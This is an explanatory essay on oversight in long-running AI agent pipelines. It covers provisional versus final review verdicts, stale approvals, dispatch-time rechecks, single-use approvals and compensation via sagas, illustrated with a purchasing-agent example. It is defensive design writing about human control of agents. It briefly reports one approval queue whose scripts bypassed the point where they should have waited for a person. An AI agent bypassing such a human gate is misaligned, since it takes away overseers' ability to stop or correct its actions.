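# Provisional and Final Oversight Verdicts in Long-Running AI Agent Pipelines

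## First verdicts, final verdicts and the work done in between

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses its next step and uses tools to carry it out, for example by running a command, editing a file, sending a message or placing an order. In a long-running agent pipeline, one or more agents work through a task of many steps over hours or days, and later steps use the results of earlier ones. People or automated checks review some of the steps. Sometimes a quick review approves a step and a slower, better-informed review rejects it after the agents have already built on the approval. The pipeline's designer has to decide in advance how much the agents may do between the two reviews.

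Some agent runs already last more than a day. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) cites a 25-hour run by the coding agent Codex and workflows lasting several days in Claude Code, a similar product. It models an application built around agents as a graph with four kinds of node: agents, tools that the agents call, data sources, and human checkpoints, where execution pauses until a person gives permission or answers a question. Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, has described a simpler arrangement for writing software. One agent broke a product specification into a list of tasks, and another built the features one at a time, leaving files that recorded its progress for the next session. In such a list, tasks four through forty may all depend on task three.

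### Where the reviewers sit

A reviewer can be a person, a fixed rule or another model. In the agent teams described in *AutoSwarm* (2026), the reviewer is normally the direct supervisor of the agent that produced the result. A specialist can assess the result instead, but the supervisor remains responsible for fitting it into the whole. In these teams, accepting a result automatically releases the tasks that were waiting for it.

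The automated approver in *Shall We Approve?* (2026) is a language model that reviews single commands from a coding agent. It reads the user's task, the history so far, the command and a report of the command's effects, then returns "allow" or "block" with a confidence and a short reason. After a block, the agent receives the reason and can look for a safer route. The workflow in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) places review at two points in a long task. Before the agent carries out a plan, the workflow asks the user about any consequential choice that remains unresolved. Before the agent reports back, another review covers the results. By default, either ten tool calls or five minutes of work is enough to trigger this later review.

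Larger pipelines use several layers of review. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, a book-length guide, recommends giving each problem to the simplest mechanism that can resolve it. Fixed rules handle exact violations, a model with a rubric handles cases that need context, and an agent handles cases that only a whole sequence of actions reveals. People calibrate these layers and "own the final verdict". Jarmak notes that the ordering comes from one practitioner's account and has not been independently measured. It still helps explain why one step gets two verdicts. The simpler reviewers answer within seconds using little information, and the few people with the records, expertise and authority answer later.

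A verdict also needs something to enforce it. Jarmak separates an advisory review, which can record a rejection while the action goes ahead, from a gate, which can change what happens next. Jarmak's own approval queue failed as a gate because, when components were missing, scripts could bypass the point where they should have waited for a person.

### What makes a verdict final

A reviewer's decision on an agent's step is a provisional verdict if the pipeline's rules still allow someone to revise it. The final verdict is the decision on that step that the rules no longer allow anyone to revise. The review delay is the time between the two verdicts, and the overturn rate is the share of provisional verdicts that final verdicts reverse.

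Under these definitions, a final verdict can be wrong. Justice Robert Jackson made the same point about the U.S. Supreme Court in his concurrence in *Brown v. Allen* (1953), writing that "we are infallible only because we are final". He observed that whenever one court reviews another, it reverses some percentage of the decisions because the two courts differ in outlook, and that a court above the Supreme Court would reverse many of the Supreme Court's own reversals. Overturn rates call for the same caution because they count disagreements between reviewers, and in some of those the first reviewer was right.

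Finality comes from a rule, which usually takes one of three forms. The first makes a designated authority's decision final. *Authority at Commit Time* (Salas, 2026) proposes a design of this kind, in which agents only make proposals and a central service checks each one against current policy and facts before it can take effect. Once the service has recorded its acceptance together with the instruction to act, a later policy change does not affect that decision, and canceling the action requires a new decision. The second form is a deadline, which makes an earlier decision final without a further ruling. Under the Social Security Administration's *Reopening and Revising Determinations and Decisions* (2017), a US benefits decision becomes final if the claimant does not appeal within the allowed period, which is 60 days in most situations. The third form makes a decision final when no further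 appeal is available, as in Jackson's example, where no court sits above the last one.

Decisions ordinarily called "final" often have exceptions. The same benefits agency may reopen a "final and binding" decision within 12 months for any reason, within two or four years (depending on the program) for good cause, and at any time for fraud. On the strict definition, a decision that someone can still reopen is provisional, so some of these decisions would remain provisional permanently. A business can't hold a purchase order indefinitely, so a pipeline's designer has to specify which verdict agents may treat as final, and route anything that surfaces afterwards into a new case.

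### Why the second verdict may differ

For example, a manufacturer might buy parts through an AI purchasing agent. At 09:00 a first reviewer approves a new supplier. At 15:00 the compliance department, whose verdict is final under the company's rules, rejects it. That rejection could have come about in three quite different ways.

The first reviewer may have made an error. Suppose the supplier's owner was already on a sanctions list at 09:00 and the reviewer missed the name. "Error" here means only that the verdict was wrong when the reviewer gave it, and the reviewer may be blameless. Under the Social Security Administration's *Conditions for reopening*, the agency may reopen a decision at any time if a person it had determined to be dead turns out to be alive. This is the same kind of error, because the person was alive when the agency made its determination and the agency learned so only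 later.

The facts may also have changed since the approval. The government puts the owner on the list at noon, three hours after a sound approval. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case, in which an application approves marking an invoice as paid, but somebody puts the vendor on a blocklist before the update runs. The request is unchanged, including its caller and target, but the earlier approval no longer authorizes it. The paper's system ties every approval to the state of the task at that moment, so a change in that state voids the approval.

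The remaining possibility is that the standard changed. At 13:00 the manufacturer starts to demand audited accounts from all new suppliers, and this supplier has none. Salas built a synthetic vendor-onboarding workflow in which a new version of a tax standard replaces the old one after the agents' first pass. The system then has to discard the tax check and the closure that relied on it, keep the check of the vendor's legal identity, and redo only the tax work. Replacing a verifier, the component that checks proposals, also counts as a change of standard, because the same proposal may pass the old verifier and fail the new one.

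An approval is stale if it was sound when the reviewer gave it but its factual or legal basis has since changed. A more careful first reviewer would catch more sanctioned owners at 09:00, but could not catch an owner who is added to the sanctions list at noon. To catch that change, someone has to check again close to dispatch, when the pipeline sends an approved action to the system that carries it out.

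Courts and agencies also distinguish the three reasons and treat them differently. The U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2021) lists the grounds on which a court will reconsider its own ruling: newly discovered evidence, clear error or manifest injustice, and an intervening change in the controlling law. The benefits rules are stricter about changes in law. Under *Good cause for reopening*, a section of the eCFR, the US government's online code of regulations, good cause includes new and material evidence, a clerical error, or an error plain on the face of the record, but not a change of legal interpretation alone. Designers of agent pipelines face the same choice whenever a policy changes mid-run. In *AutoSwarm*, a change to what a task must deliver cancels the earlier acceptance and sends the work back for reassessment. Salas applies a new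 policy to pending proposals but not to those the service has already accepted.

### Six hours of work on one approval

The purchasing agent, meanwhile, has not been idle. Its day looks like this.

| Time | Event | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | First reviewer approves the supplier (provisional verdict) | The supplier's application |
| 09:20 | Agent drafts a purchase order | The approval |
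| 10:00 | Agent draws up a delivery schedule | The draft order |
| 11:30 | Agent pays a deposit to reserve production capacity | The approval and the draft order |
| 13:30 | Agent sends the supplier a confidential specification | The approval and the delivery schedule |
| 15:00 | Compliance rejects the supplier (final verdict) | Its own investigation |

The four entries between the verdicts are dependent actions, meaning later actions that used the result of an approved step or relied on its approval. The link can be indirect. The agent drew up the delivery schedule from the draft order without consulting the approval, but the order would not exist without the approval. A search of the records at 15:00 for actions that cite the approval would miss the schedule.

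Programmers call this a race because the outcome depends on which of two independent processes finishes first. If compliance had answered at 11:00, the company would have lost a draft and a schedule. Jarmak writes more generally that if an agent keeps acting while a review is pending, "rejection may arrive after dependent effects have occurred". Stopping everything during the review would prevent this, but Jarmak adds that one doubtful case can then hold up unrelated, low-risk work, which here would mean the agent's dealings with every other supplier.

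So a pause needs a definition. Jarmak asks whether it covers the single action, the agent's whole course of work, the code repository or the entire fleet of agents. Jarmak also asks which records must be preserved during the pause, which later actions are forbidden, what ends the pause and how the system rejects a stale approval. In the supplier example, a sensible definition might let the agent keep drafting but not pay or write to the supplier. If the company had written this down beforehand, it would have kept its deposit and its specification.

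Agents also have to handle late answers. The benchmark *Async-RBench* (2026) tests whether an agent that coordinates others can tell provisional information from evidence that a piece of work is complete. It also covers late authoritative results, where the right response may be to revise one dependent file, leave unaffected test results alone and rerun only the relevant checks. The purchasing agent has a similar task at 15:00, when it should withdraw the order and the schedule without changing purchases from other suppliers.

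### What can happen at 15:00

Four terms describe the state of the company's affairs after the rejection.

To commit is to make a change permanent and visible to others. A shopkeeper who drafts a new price list at home commits it by taping it up in the shop window. Rollback restores the recorded state from before an action, as when a student who has spoiled an essay reopens last night's saved copy. Compensation is a new action that offsets an earlier one without erasing it. When a shop refunds a coat, the buyer's bank statement shows both the purchase and the refund. Residue is the harm or change that remains after rollback or compensation. If a sender recalls an email, a colleague who has already read it still knows what it said.

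Writers on agents often use "rollback" more loosely. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) uses it for both a return to an earlier checkpoint and any available compensating actions for effects already committed. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, also applies it to undoing a payment. The narrow sense is more useful in the supplier example, because the company can restore its own files alone but needs the supplier's cooperation to get its money back. *Revisable by Design* (2026) makes nearly the same distinction. An agent's context, the text it is working from, can always be returned to an earlier point, but the agent's changes to the outside world are only partly reversible.

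At 15:00, then, the company should roll back the draft order and the delivery schedule, and nobody outside it need know of them. It can compensate for the deposit with a refund, if the supplier agrees. The specification is mostly residue, because even if the supplier promises to delete the file, its engineers have had an hour and a half to read it. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) notes in its discussion of recovery that software has the same limits. Restoring a local file does not retract a release, and canceling a tool call does not remove data that someone has already copied. Salas writes that later entries in a ledger can record an outside effect, compensate for it or escalate it, but they "cannot make the original effect unhappen".

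### Three positions

Agents can wait to act on a step until the verdict on it is final, much as databases using two-phase commit make no part of a shared change permanent until every participant is ready. They can also act on the provisional verdict at once and repair the damage if it is reversed. Sagas, which are long transactions made of small steps, deal with failure this way, using a compensating action for each step. A middle option is to work ahead, where agents continue with internal work but prepare each payment or message as a staged effect and hold it until someone authorizes its release.

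The people who hold these positions disagree on four questions. The first is how often final verdicts reverse provisional ones, and how late the reversals come. The second is how far dependent work has spread by then, and whether anyone can find all of it. The third is how much of that work the company can roll back or compensate for, and what effects remain. The fourth is how much time, money and business the company loses by waiting for final verdicts that match the provisional ones.

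## The case for waiting until the verdict is final

The strictest of the three positions is that an agent should never act on a decision that someone can still withdraw. Under this rule, the purchasing agent would have had no dealings with the new supplier between 09:00 and 15:00 and would have worked on other purchases. The only harm from the compliance department's rejection would then have been a six-hour delay for the manufacturer.

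Waiting for the final verdict is appealing partly because it requires few estimates. The designer only has to estimate how much harm the delay will do. Letting agents act on a provisional verdict also requires estimating how often verdicts are reversed, how far the effects of acting early spread, and how hard they are to repair, and a new pipeline has no records on which to base those estimates.

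Database engineers faced the same choice decades ago and mostly chose to wait, even though undoing a database change is far easier than taking back a letter a company has sent.

### Values that may still disappear

A database transaction is one run of a program that reads and writes shared data, such as a transfer between two bank accounts. The database makes the transaction's changes permanent if it commits and undoes them if it aborts. Bernstein, Hadzilacos and Goodman (1987), in *The Problem*, the opening chapter of their textbook on databases, treat a commit as a guarantee that the database will not abort the transaction later. They write that users should not trust a transaction's output until the transaction commits. A cash machine, for instance, should not pay out banknotes while the bank's system might still abort the withdrawal.

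A provisional verdict resembles a value that a transaction has written but not committed, because others can see it and it may still be withdrawn. An agent that acts on such a verdict performs what database engineers call a dirty read. *A Critique of ANSI SQL Isolation Levels* writes the harmful pattern as W1(x), then R2(x), then A1 and C2 in either order: transaction 1 writes item x, transaction 2 reads it, and then transaction 1 aborts and transaction 2 commits. Transaction 2's permanent result then depends on a value the database has erased.

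With three transactions the damage travels further. Suppose the manufacturer kept its approvals, orders and schedules in one database:

- T1 writes "approved" in the supplier's entry.
- T2 reads that entry and writes a purchase order.
- T3 reads the order and writes a delivery schedule.

If T1 now aborts, the database has to abort T2, which read the supplier's entry, and then T3, which read the order but never read the supplier's entry. This is called a cascading abort. UNSW's lecture slides *Schedule Properties* include a similar chain, in which the last transaction to abort shares no data with the first.

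The problem is worse if T2 commits before T1 aborts. The database must then either let the order stand without the approval it relied on, or abort the order and break its guarantee that committed transactions are permanent. Bernstein, Hadzilacos and Goodman consider both outcomes unacceptable.

Their remedy is to restrict the order in which transactions may read, write and commit. Database theorists call such an ordering a schedule and distinguish three classes of safe schedule.

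| Class of schedule | Restriction | Effect in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Recoverable | A transaction commits only after every transaction whose values it read has committed | T2 and T3 may run early but must delay their commits. If T1 aborts, both abort |
| Cascade-avoiding | A transaction reads only committed values | T2 cannot read the supplier's entry until T1 ends. If T1 aborts, no other transaction has to |
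| Strict | A transaction neither reads nor overwrites a value until the transaction that wrote it has ended | As above, and no other transaction can change the supplier's entry until T1 ends |

Every strict schedule avoids cascades, and every cascade-avoiding schedule is recoverable, as *Chapter 2* (2025), a blog commentary on the textbook, sets out.

The extra restriction in strict schedules exists because many databases undo an aborted write by restoring the value saved before it. Suppose the supplier's payment term is 30 days. T1 changes it to 45, T2 changes it to 60 without reading it, and T1 aborts. Restoring the value saved before T1's write gives 30 and destroys T2's change. If T2 then aborts as well, the database restores 45, which only the aborted T1 wrote. The same fault occurs when agents edit the same file in turn, because restoring the copy from before the first agent's rejected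 edit also deletes the second agent's good one.

Bernstein, Hadzilacos and Goodman give two reasons not to let cascades happen. The system has to keep track of which transaction read from which, and one abort may force "uncontrollably many transactions" to abort with it. They write that, in practice, designers build databases to avoid cascades altogether. I think this is the best evidence for waiting that database practice offers, because databases are very well suited to undoing things. A database handles every read and write of its own data and can restore old values exactly.

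An agent pipeline has those advantages for only part of what its agents do. The textbook describes a similar gap even in ordinary databases. A transaction displays a figure before it commits, a user enters something based on that figure into a second transaction, and then the first transaction aborts. The second should abort too, but the database has no record of the link because the user made it outside the system. Agents create such links whenever they read a result in one system and type it into another, and tracing those links afterwards is a separate problem.

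The textbook's answer is to hold back a transaction's output until it commits. This fails when the transaction has to show the user something and get a reply, since the user cannot answer a message they have not received. The purchasing agent would have the same problem if compliance needed an answer from the supplier before ruling, but the agent could not write to the supplier until compliance ruled. A rule of waiting therefore needs an exception for steps the review depends on.

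The comparison with databases also has a weakness. Many database transactions last a fraction of a second, while the compliance review took six hours, so waiting delays a pipeline much longer. According to *Systematic definition and classification of data anomalies in DBMS* (2021), most commercial databases by default use a level of protection below the strongest one so that they can process more transactions. They seldom need to allow dirty reads to do this, though, because only the weakest of the four standard levels permits them. A cascade-avoiding database also delays only the transactions that try to read the uncommitted item.

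### When several parties have to agree

A final verdict often needs more than one party. Several databases usually use two-phase commit to make a change together, and *Distributed Recovery*, a later chapter of the same textbook, sets out the steps. For example, the manufacturer's purchasing system might coordinate an order that the accounts system and the factory's planning system must both record.

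1. The coordinator asks each participant to vote.
2. Each participant answers yes or no. A participant that votes no aborts its part at once. A participant that votes yes first writes the vote to permanent storage, so that the vote survives a crash.
3. If every vote is yes, including the coordinator's own, the coordinator records "commit" and then tells the participants. If a vote is no or fails to arrive in time, it tells those that voted yes to abort.
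4. Each participant that voted yes waits for this message and carries it out.

A participant does not make its change permanent based only on its own yes vote, and it cannot reverse a decision once it has reached one.

The trouble is that a participant can abort on its own before it votes yes, but afterwards it can neither commit nor abort until it receives the decision. Suppose the accounts system has voted yes and reserved $20,000 when the coordinator crashes. It can't safely release the money, because the planning system may already have received the order to commit, and it can't safely pay, because the coordinator may have decided to abort. The accounts system is blocked, and the money stays reserved, until the decision arrives.

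The accounts system can ask the planning system for help. If the planning system knows the decision, the accounts system follows it. If the planning system has not voted yet, it can abort, and the accounts system then aborts too. But if the planning system has also voted yes and heard nothing, both remain blocked until the coordinator recovers. *Distributed Recovery* states that if messages can fail to get through, or all the machines can fail at once, every protocol of this kind may leave a participant blocked.

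Later designs handle failures better. *Chapter 7* (2025), another commentary from the same blog, contrasts two-phase commit with Paxos, a protocol in which a majority of machines can reach a decision without the others. Paxos keeps its decisions correct under any network conditions, but makes progress only when the network is reliable enough.

A pipeline with one compliance officer as its final authority has a single point of failure, like a system with one coordinator. If the officer falls ill, every step that needs the officer's verdict stops, and the company can't use the budget or stock reserved for those steps elsewhere. A deputy or a panel reduces this risk. A deadline that treats silence as approval also ends the wait, but it makes the first reviewer's verdict final without the better-informed review that was the reason for waiting.

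### Two people before anyone acts

Article 14(5) of the EU AI Act sets a rule of this kind for remote biometric identification, in which a system identifies people without their active involvement, for example by comparing a face from a security camera with a database of faces. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the organization using the system may take "no action or decision" on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

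The rule is narrower than it might seem. The European Commission's examples of systems outside the category include checks that a person is who they claim to be, and facial recognition at a stadium entrance, where visitors step up to the camera.

The rule exists because an incorrect match can have significant consequences for the person, according to Recital 73 of the Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reprints. The recital also allows both checkers to come from one organization and one of them to be the system's operator, so they could easily miss the same errors. The article sets how much checking must come before the first action, but it does not rule out revising the checkers' confirmation later.

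Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to disregard, override or reverse its output and to stop the system. Remote biometric identification is the only use for which the article forbids acting on the output before people have confirmed it. Because this requirement is narrow, it supports waiting at some steps better than waiting at every step.

Even within that class, the two-person requirement does not apply to systems for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. A false match in these fields can deprive someone of their liberty. A separate rule in the Act, on police use of real-time identification in public places, has a similar exception for urgent cases. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 35*, the police should normally get authorization from a court or an independent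 authority first, but may begin without it when getting it beforehand is objectively impossible.

The two-person rule does not apply yet either. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, delays this part of the Act for such systems until 2 December 2027. Systems already on the market by then come under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

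For agents in general, Article 14(5) is only an analogy. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) points out that the Act has no legal definition of an agent and regulates AI systems according to what they do. A purchasing agent does not fall under the two-person rule merely because it acts on its own.

### A final verdict can still go out of date

Waiting protects the manufacturer against a reviewer changing their mind, but a final approval can become outdated just as a provisional one can. If compliance had approved the supplier at 15:00 and the government had imposed sanctions on its owner that evening, an order sent the next morning would still have gone to a supplier with a sanctioned owner.

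Waiting can even make this more likely, because a thorough review takes longer than a quick one and the facts the reviewer gathered at the start get older in the meantime. So a pipeline that waits still needs the second check close to dispatch.

*Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues, 2026) specifies such a check. Its example is an insurance agent that may approve claims below $5,000 without senior review. The agent approves a claim at $4,800, but before the payment goes out, a revised estimate raises the loss to $7,200.

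Their controller, a program that uses fixed rules and makes no calls to a language model, first records what the approval is based on. For this claim, this includes the amount, the $5,000 limit, the agent's authority, the required evidence and the version of the policy in force. The controller keeps the approval separate from what the paper calls an allowance, the current permission to carry out the approved action.

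New events go into a log that nobody can rewrite. When one arrives, the controller compares it with the record. A corrected phone number would leave the allowance in place if the approval did not depend on it. The $7,200 estimate changes a recorded input, so the controller voids the allowance and applies the rules again. The claim now needs senior review, and the payment stays on hold until a senior reviewer has decided and the controller has rechecked all the current requirements. If a third estimate brought the loss back to $4,800, the old allowance would still be void and the controller would have to issue a new one.

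The last check comes at dispatch, when the component that holds the payment credentials checks with the controller that the allowance is still current before sending the payment. The system must keep new events out of the log between this check and the sending. Otherwise the revised estimate could arrive in that gap and the stale payment would go through. Some databases use a very similar method, in which a transaction runs without waiting and the database checks, just before the commit, that nothing the transaction read has changed. Here, according to the paper, the "reads" can include policies and approvals, and days can pass between the reads and the final check.

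Bhadane and colleagues acknowledge that a simpler system could catch the $7,200 claim by comparing the amount with the limit at dispatch. Their second example better shows what the record adds. A senior underwriter approves an application for commercial property insurance after reviewing its three exceptions to the guidelines. An inspector then reports a fourth. A check that looks only for senior approval would let the agent issue the policy. The controller has a record that the approval covered three exceptions, so it voids the allowance and holds back the policy.

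The paper proves that no action the controller supervises goes out on a stale allowance, but the proof depends on two demanding assumptions, that every consequential action passes through the controller and that every relevant event reaches the log before dispatch. If the inspector's report is sitting in an unopened email, or the record omits a fact the approval depended on, the policy goes out and the guarantee still formally holds.

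### What the 42-case replay found

Bhadane and colleagues tested whether their design behaves as specified by running it on 42 scripted cases, 27 with a built-in failure and 15 without. Each case was an ordered list of events, with scripted proposals in place of a live agent. They compared their controller with a system that judged each proposal only once. Under the facts and rules at the end of each case, 23 of the proposed actions were not allowed.

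| Outcome | Judged once | Rechecked after changes and at dispatch |
|---|---|---|
| Inadmissible actions that took effect, of 23 | 15 | 1 |
| Proposed actions escalated to a human, of 43 | 5 | 14 |
| Failure-free cases held without need, of 15 | 0 | 1 |

Both systems stopped the eight actions that were already inadmissible when the agent proposed them. The difference came entirely from the 15 approvals that went stale later. Rechecking held 14 of the actions they covered before dispatch. The remaining action was dispatched while its approval was valid, but the facts changed before its outside effect was complete, so the system had to compensate for it. The needless hold came from a claim whose amount changed but stayed within the same authority limit.

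The gap between 15 and 1 is weak evidence of how much a real company would gain. The authors wrote the cases and the rules, and the comparison system was designed not to recheck approvals, so it was bound to miss every one that went stale. They say a system that applies current policy at dispatch could detect many of the same changes, but they did not test against one. Two of the four authors have addresses at runctrl.ai, which suggests a commercial interest in the approach. The replay does show that the mechanism works as specified on cases built for it.

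A further comparison tested how much the record should include. One version of the controller voided an allowance after any change to the case, while a selective version did so only when a fact listed as relevant changed. On five additional cases full of irrelevant events, the first version made 74 repeat decisions and voided five allowances unnecessarily, while the selective version did neither. Both versions caught all 15 stale approvals in the main set. However, the relevant facts in this test were listed by hand, and people building a real pipeline may not know all of them. Listing too few lets stale approvals survive, and listing too many makes reviewers see the same cases repeatedly.

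The rise in escalations from 5 to 14 matters to the case for waiting because facts can change again during the new review. In a simple model, relevant changes arrive at random, at an average rate of λ a day, and each review takes d days. The chance that nothing changes during a review is then e^(−λd), and the average number of reviews needed to get one with no changes is e^(λd). With one relevant change a day, a six-hour review has a 78% chance of finishing before the facts change. A three-day review has only a 5% chance, so the action would need about 20 reviews on average. Strict waiting can therefore stall a step almost indefinitely when reviews are slow and facts change quickly, unless the reviewer may assess just the change instead of starting over.

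### Using an approval only once

Even a final, up-to-date approval can cause harm if an agent uses it twice. Suppose the agent pays a deposit, the bank's confirmation gets lost, and the agent tries again. Nothing relevant has changed, so checking whether the approval is out of date wouldn't stop the second payment.

In *From Evidence to Effect*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) allow each approval to be used only once. If the approved effect is a change in the pipeline's own database, a single transaction checks that the approval is valid and unused, marks it as used and records the effect. Because a transaction either completes in full or changes nothing, a crash cannot leave the change in place with the approval still unused.

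A bank transfer, like any outside effect, cannot be part of the pipeline's own transaction. Instead, the transaction checks the approval, marks it as used and reserves a unique key for the payment. The bank, or whoever receives the request, must check that the authority behind it is still current and accept at most one payment per key. If the confirmation is lost, the pipeline looks up the key and, if the payment went through, retrieves the receipt. If the payment definitely did not go through, the pipeline may try again after rechecking the permissions and the approved material. If the pipeline cannot determine whether the payment went through, the payment stays pending, like a participant in two-phase commit that voted yes and then lost its coordinator.

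A test ran 120 scripted cases on the complete system and on each version with one safeguard removed. The complete system produced no unsafe effects. Without the single-use rule, repeated requests caused 12 unsafe effects. A version that could not tell continuous permission from permission that had been revoked and later restored caused six. Removing the lookup for lost confirmations caused no unsafe effects, but six actions that should have finished did not.

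A separate test used 24 live runs in which a permission changed while the agent's call was in progress. The system blocked the call's effect in all 12 runs where the change was relevant and allowed it in all 12 where the change was unrelated. These tests are small, but the comparison here was fairer than in the 42-case replay. Two other complete implementations, including an independent guard written in the database language SQL, did equally well in both tests, so the protection comes from the checks rather than from one particular piece of software.

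This depends on the receiver. An ordinary email service may not recognize such keys, so if a confirmation were lost, the agent would have to risk either sending the message twice or not sending it at all.

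## The case for acting on the first verdict and repairing later

Suppose compliance rejects one new supplier in twenty. If the purchasing agent always waits for compliance, the manufacturer delays nineteen sound purchases by six hours each, 114 hours in all, for each cleanup it avoids. People who prefer to act at 09:00 and repair later think most pipelines are like this. First verdicts usually stand, they argue, and the company loses less by repairing the other cases than by waiting.

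Supporters of acting on the first verdict also object that waiting delays people who have nothing to do with the review, since every task that needs the parts must wait too. They consider it normal to correct mistakes afterwards. Shops take back coats, airlines rebook passengers and banks reverse entries, and none of them stops doing business until every decision is certain.

### Guesses and apologies

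Helland and Campbell make this argument in *Building on Quicksand* (2009) about systems that keep copies of the same data on several machines. A machine can check with the others before it answers a customer, or it can answer at once and update the other machines later. If it answers at once, it acts on partial knowledge, and the business may promise something it can't deliver. They think checking first is often worse. They write that production systems rarely use two-phase commit, a protocol for agreeing before acting, because it makes systems fragile and less available. They say it is particularly rare between parties that don't share an authority.

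"Building on Quicksand" sorts all computing into "memories, guesses, and apologies". A memory is what one machine has seen, a guess is any action it takes based on that memory, and an apology is what the business owes when fuller information shows the guess was wrong. For the manufacturer, the supplier's application is the memory, the purchase order is the guess, and the cancellation at 15:00 is the apology.

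Banks have long worked this way. In one of the paper's examples, you deposit your brother-in-law's check for $100, and your balance rises at once from $1,000 to $1,100. The check then bounces, and the bank takes back the $100 and charges you a $30 fee. The bank gave you the money early because of your good record, which was the only information it had. It would have put a hold on the money for a less reliable customer. If you had already spent the $1,100, your account would have been overdrawn, a risk the bank accepts as a business decision.

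How much a system verifies before acting can also depend on the stakes. Helland and Campbell suggest that one machine might clear a check for less than $10,000 by itself but consult all the other machines about a larger one. A bookseller can promise a Harry Potter novel based on a local stock count, but should coordinate strictly before selling its only Gutenberg Bible.

A limit of this kind needs care with agents because it applies to each check separately. An agent that pays a supplier $60,000 in ten installments of $6,000 stays under the limit every time, and if compliance then rejects the supplier, all ten payments will have been mistakes. A limit on the total paid to one supplier between the two verdicts would work better.

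Helland and Campbell admit that systems built this way "just screw up more often and sort the mess out later". But they argue that strict checking wouldn't eliminate apologies either. In their example, a bookseller uses a system that can't promise the same book twice and reserves the last copy for a customer. The bookseller still has to apologize if a forklift runs over the book.

The comparison with review is imperfect because a reviewer's errors can be systematic. When two machines each clear a check against the same balance, errors usually come from bad timing and are therefore scattered. But a first reviewer who never looks at the sanctions list will approve every sanctioned supplier who applies, leaving many mistakes to repair at once.

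Programmers follow a similar practice with shared code. Under the Apache Software Foundation's commit-then-review policy, developers with permission to change an open-source project's code do so first, and their colleagues review the change afterwards. A colleague with a technical objection can veto the change, and the developers then remove it. This works well because the project keeps every earlier version of the code and can restore one in minutes. It protects users much less if the project releases the change before anyone has reviewed it.

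### Sagas

Database researchers worked out a general method of repair in the 1980s. *SAGAS* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) addresses long-lived transactions, which can last hours or days, as when an insurance company processes claims. The database usually locks everything such a transaction touches until it commits, which delays the shorter, more common transactions. Long transactions also cause more deadlocks, in which transactions wait for one another and none can proceed. In an analysis the paper cites, deadlock frequency grows with the fourth power of transaction size, so a transaction that uses twice as many items causes sixteen times as many deadlocks.

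Their solution is to split the long transaction into a series of short ones, T1, T2, …, Tn. Each commits as soon as it finishes and releases its locks. The programmer supplies a compensating transaction Ci for each Ti, and the whole series is a saga. The system guarantees that one of two sequences will run:

- T1, T2, …, Tn, if everything succeeds;
- T1, …, Tj, Cj, …, C2, C1, if the saga stops after step j.

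The compensations run in reverse order so that the system offsets a later step before the earlier one it built on. They don't have to restore the database's earlier state. If Ti reserved a seat on a flight, Ci subtracts one from the current number of reservations. Writing back the number from before Ti would erase bookings that other customers made in the meantime.

Running the compensations is called backward recovery. In forward recovery, the system resumes the saga from a save-point, a stored copy of the program's state, and completes the missing steps. A system can combine the two. Suppose it runs T1 and T2, takes a save-point, runs T3 and crashes during T4. It then aborts T4, runs C3 and restarts from T3. If the system takes a save-point before every step and nobody may abort the saga on purpose, it needs no compensations. That suits a job like paying interest into every account at a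 bank, provided each step will succeed if retried enough times.

A saga releases locks early, so other programs can see its intermediate results. Garcia-Molina and Salem give the example of a saga that withdraws money from one account in transaction T1 and pays it into another in T3. An audit that runs between the two finds money missing. They suggest recording the sum in a separate table of funds in transit, which the audit must include. An agent pipeline could similarly label results "awaiting final verdict" and require later agents to read the label.

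Sagas also avoid the cascading aborts described earlier, but only by not undoing the work that other programs based on a transaction's results. When a saga has parallel branches, a transaction in one branch may read data that T1 wrote in another, and the system can compensate for T1 without first compensating for the transaction that read its data. This rarely matters for a count of airline seats, since the count is correct again after the cancellation. It matters more for the approval of a supplier, because work that another program based on the approval may be worthless once the approval is withdrawn.

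### The supplier's day as a saga

The purchasing agent's work fits this pattern fairly well.

| Step | Compensation |
|---|---|
| T1 (09:20): draft the purchase order | C1: cancel the draft |
| T2 (10:00): draw up the delivery schedule | C2: withdraw the schedule |
| T3 (11:30): pay the deposit | C3: request a refund |
| T4 (13:30): send the confidential specification | C4: ask the supplier to delete the file and confirm in writing |

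When compliance rejects the supplier at 15:00, the agent runs C4, C3, C2 and C1, in that order. Starting with C4 is sensible because any delay gives the supplier's engineers more time with the specification. But the refund in C3 might take a week. If the system runs compensations strictly one at a time and counts C3 as complete only when the money arrives, the schedule stays in force all week and the factory plans around parts that aren't coming. The schedule and the deposit both depend on the draft order but not on each other, so the agent can withdraw the schedule while it waits for the refund.

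Suppose also that at 11:00 a sales agent read the schedule and promised delivery in March to a customer. C2 withdraws the schedule, but nothing in the purchasing agent's saga withdraws the promise.

The original design also does not allow for a verdict that arrives after the last step. Garcia-Molina and Salem point out that the last step needs no compensation if it commits at the same moment as the saga ends, since the system never undoes a completed saga. If the agent's saga had ended with the specification at 13:30, C4 would not have existed, and there would have been no open saga to abort at 15:00. A pipeline with late verdicts therefore has to give every step a compensation, including the last, and keep the saga open until the final verdict. This adds little overhead, because a saga that has finished its steps holds no locks while it waits.

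The manufacturer still needs its parts. With a save-point from before T1, the agent can run the compensations and start again with another supplier. A computer crash at 10:30 would call for forward recovery instead. The approval would still stand at that point, so the agent could go on to pay the deposit.

### Releasing locks before the decision

In *An Optimistic Commit Protocol for Distributed Transaction Management*, Levy, Korth and Silberschatz (1991) applied compensation to two-phase commit. Under their protocol, the manufacturer's accounts system makes its part of the change and releases its locks as soon as it has voted yes, on the assumption that the others will agree, instead of keeping the $20,000 reserved until the coordinator decides. It has nothing more to do unless the decision is to abort, in which case it runs a compensating transaction that puts the $20,000 back.

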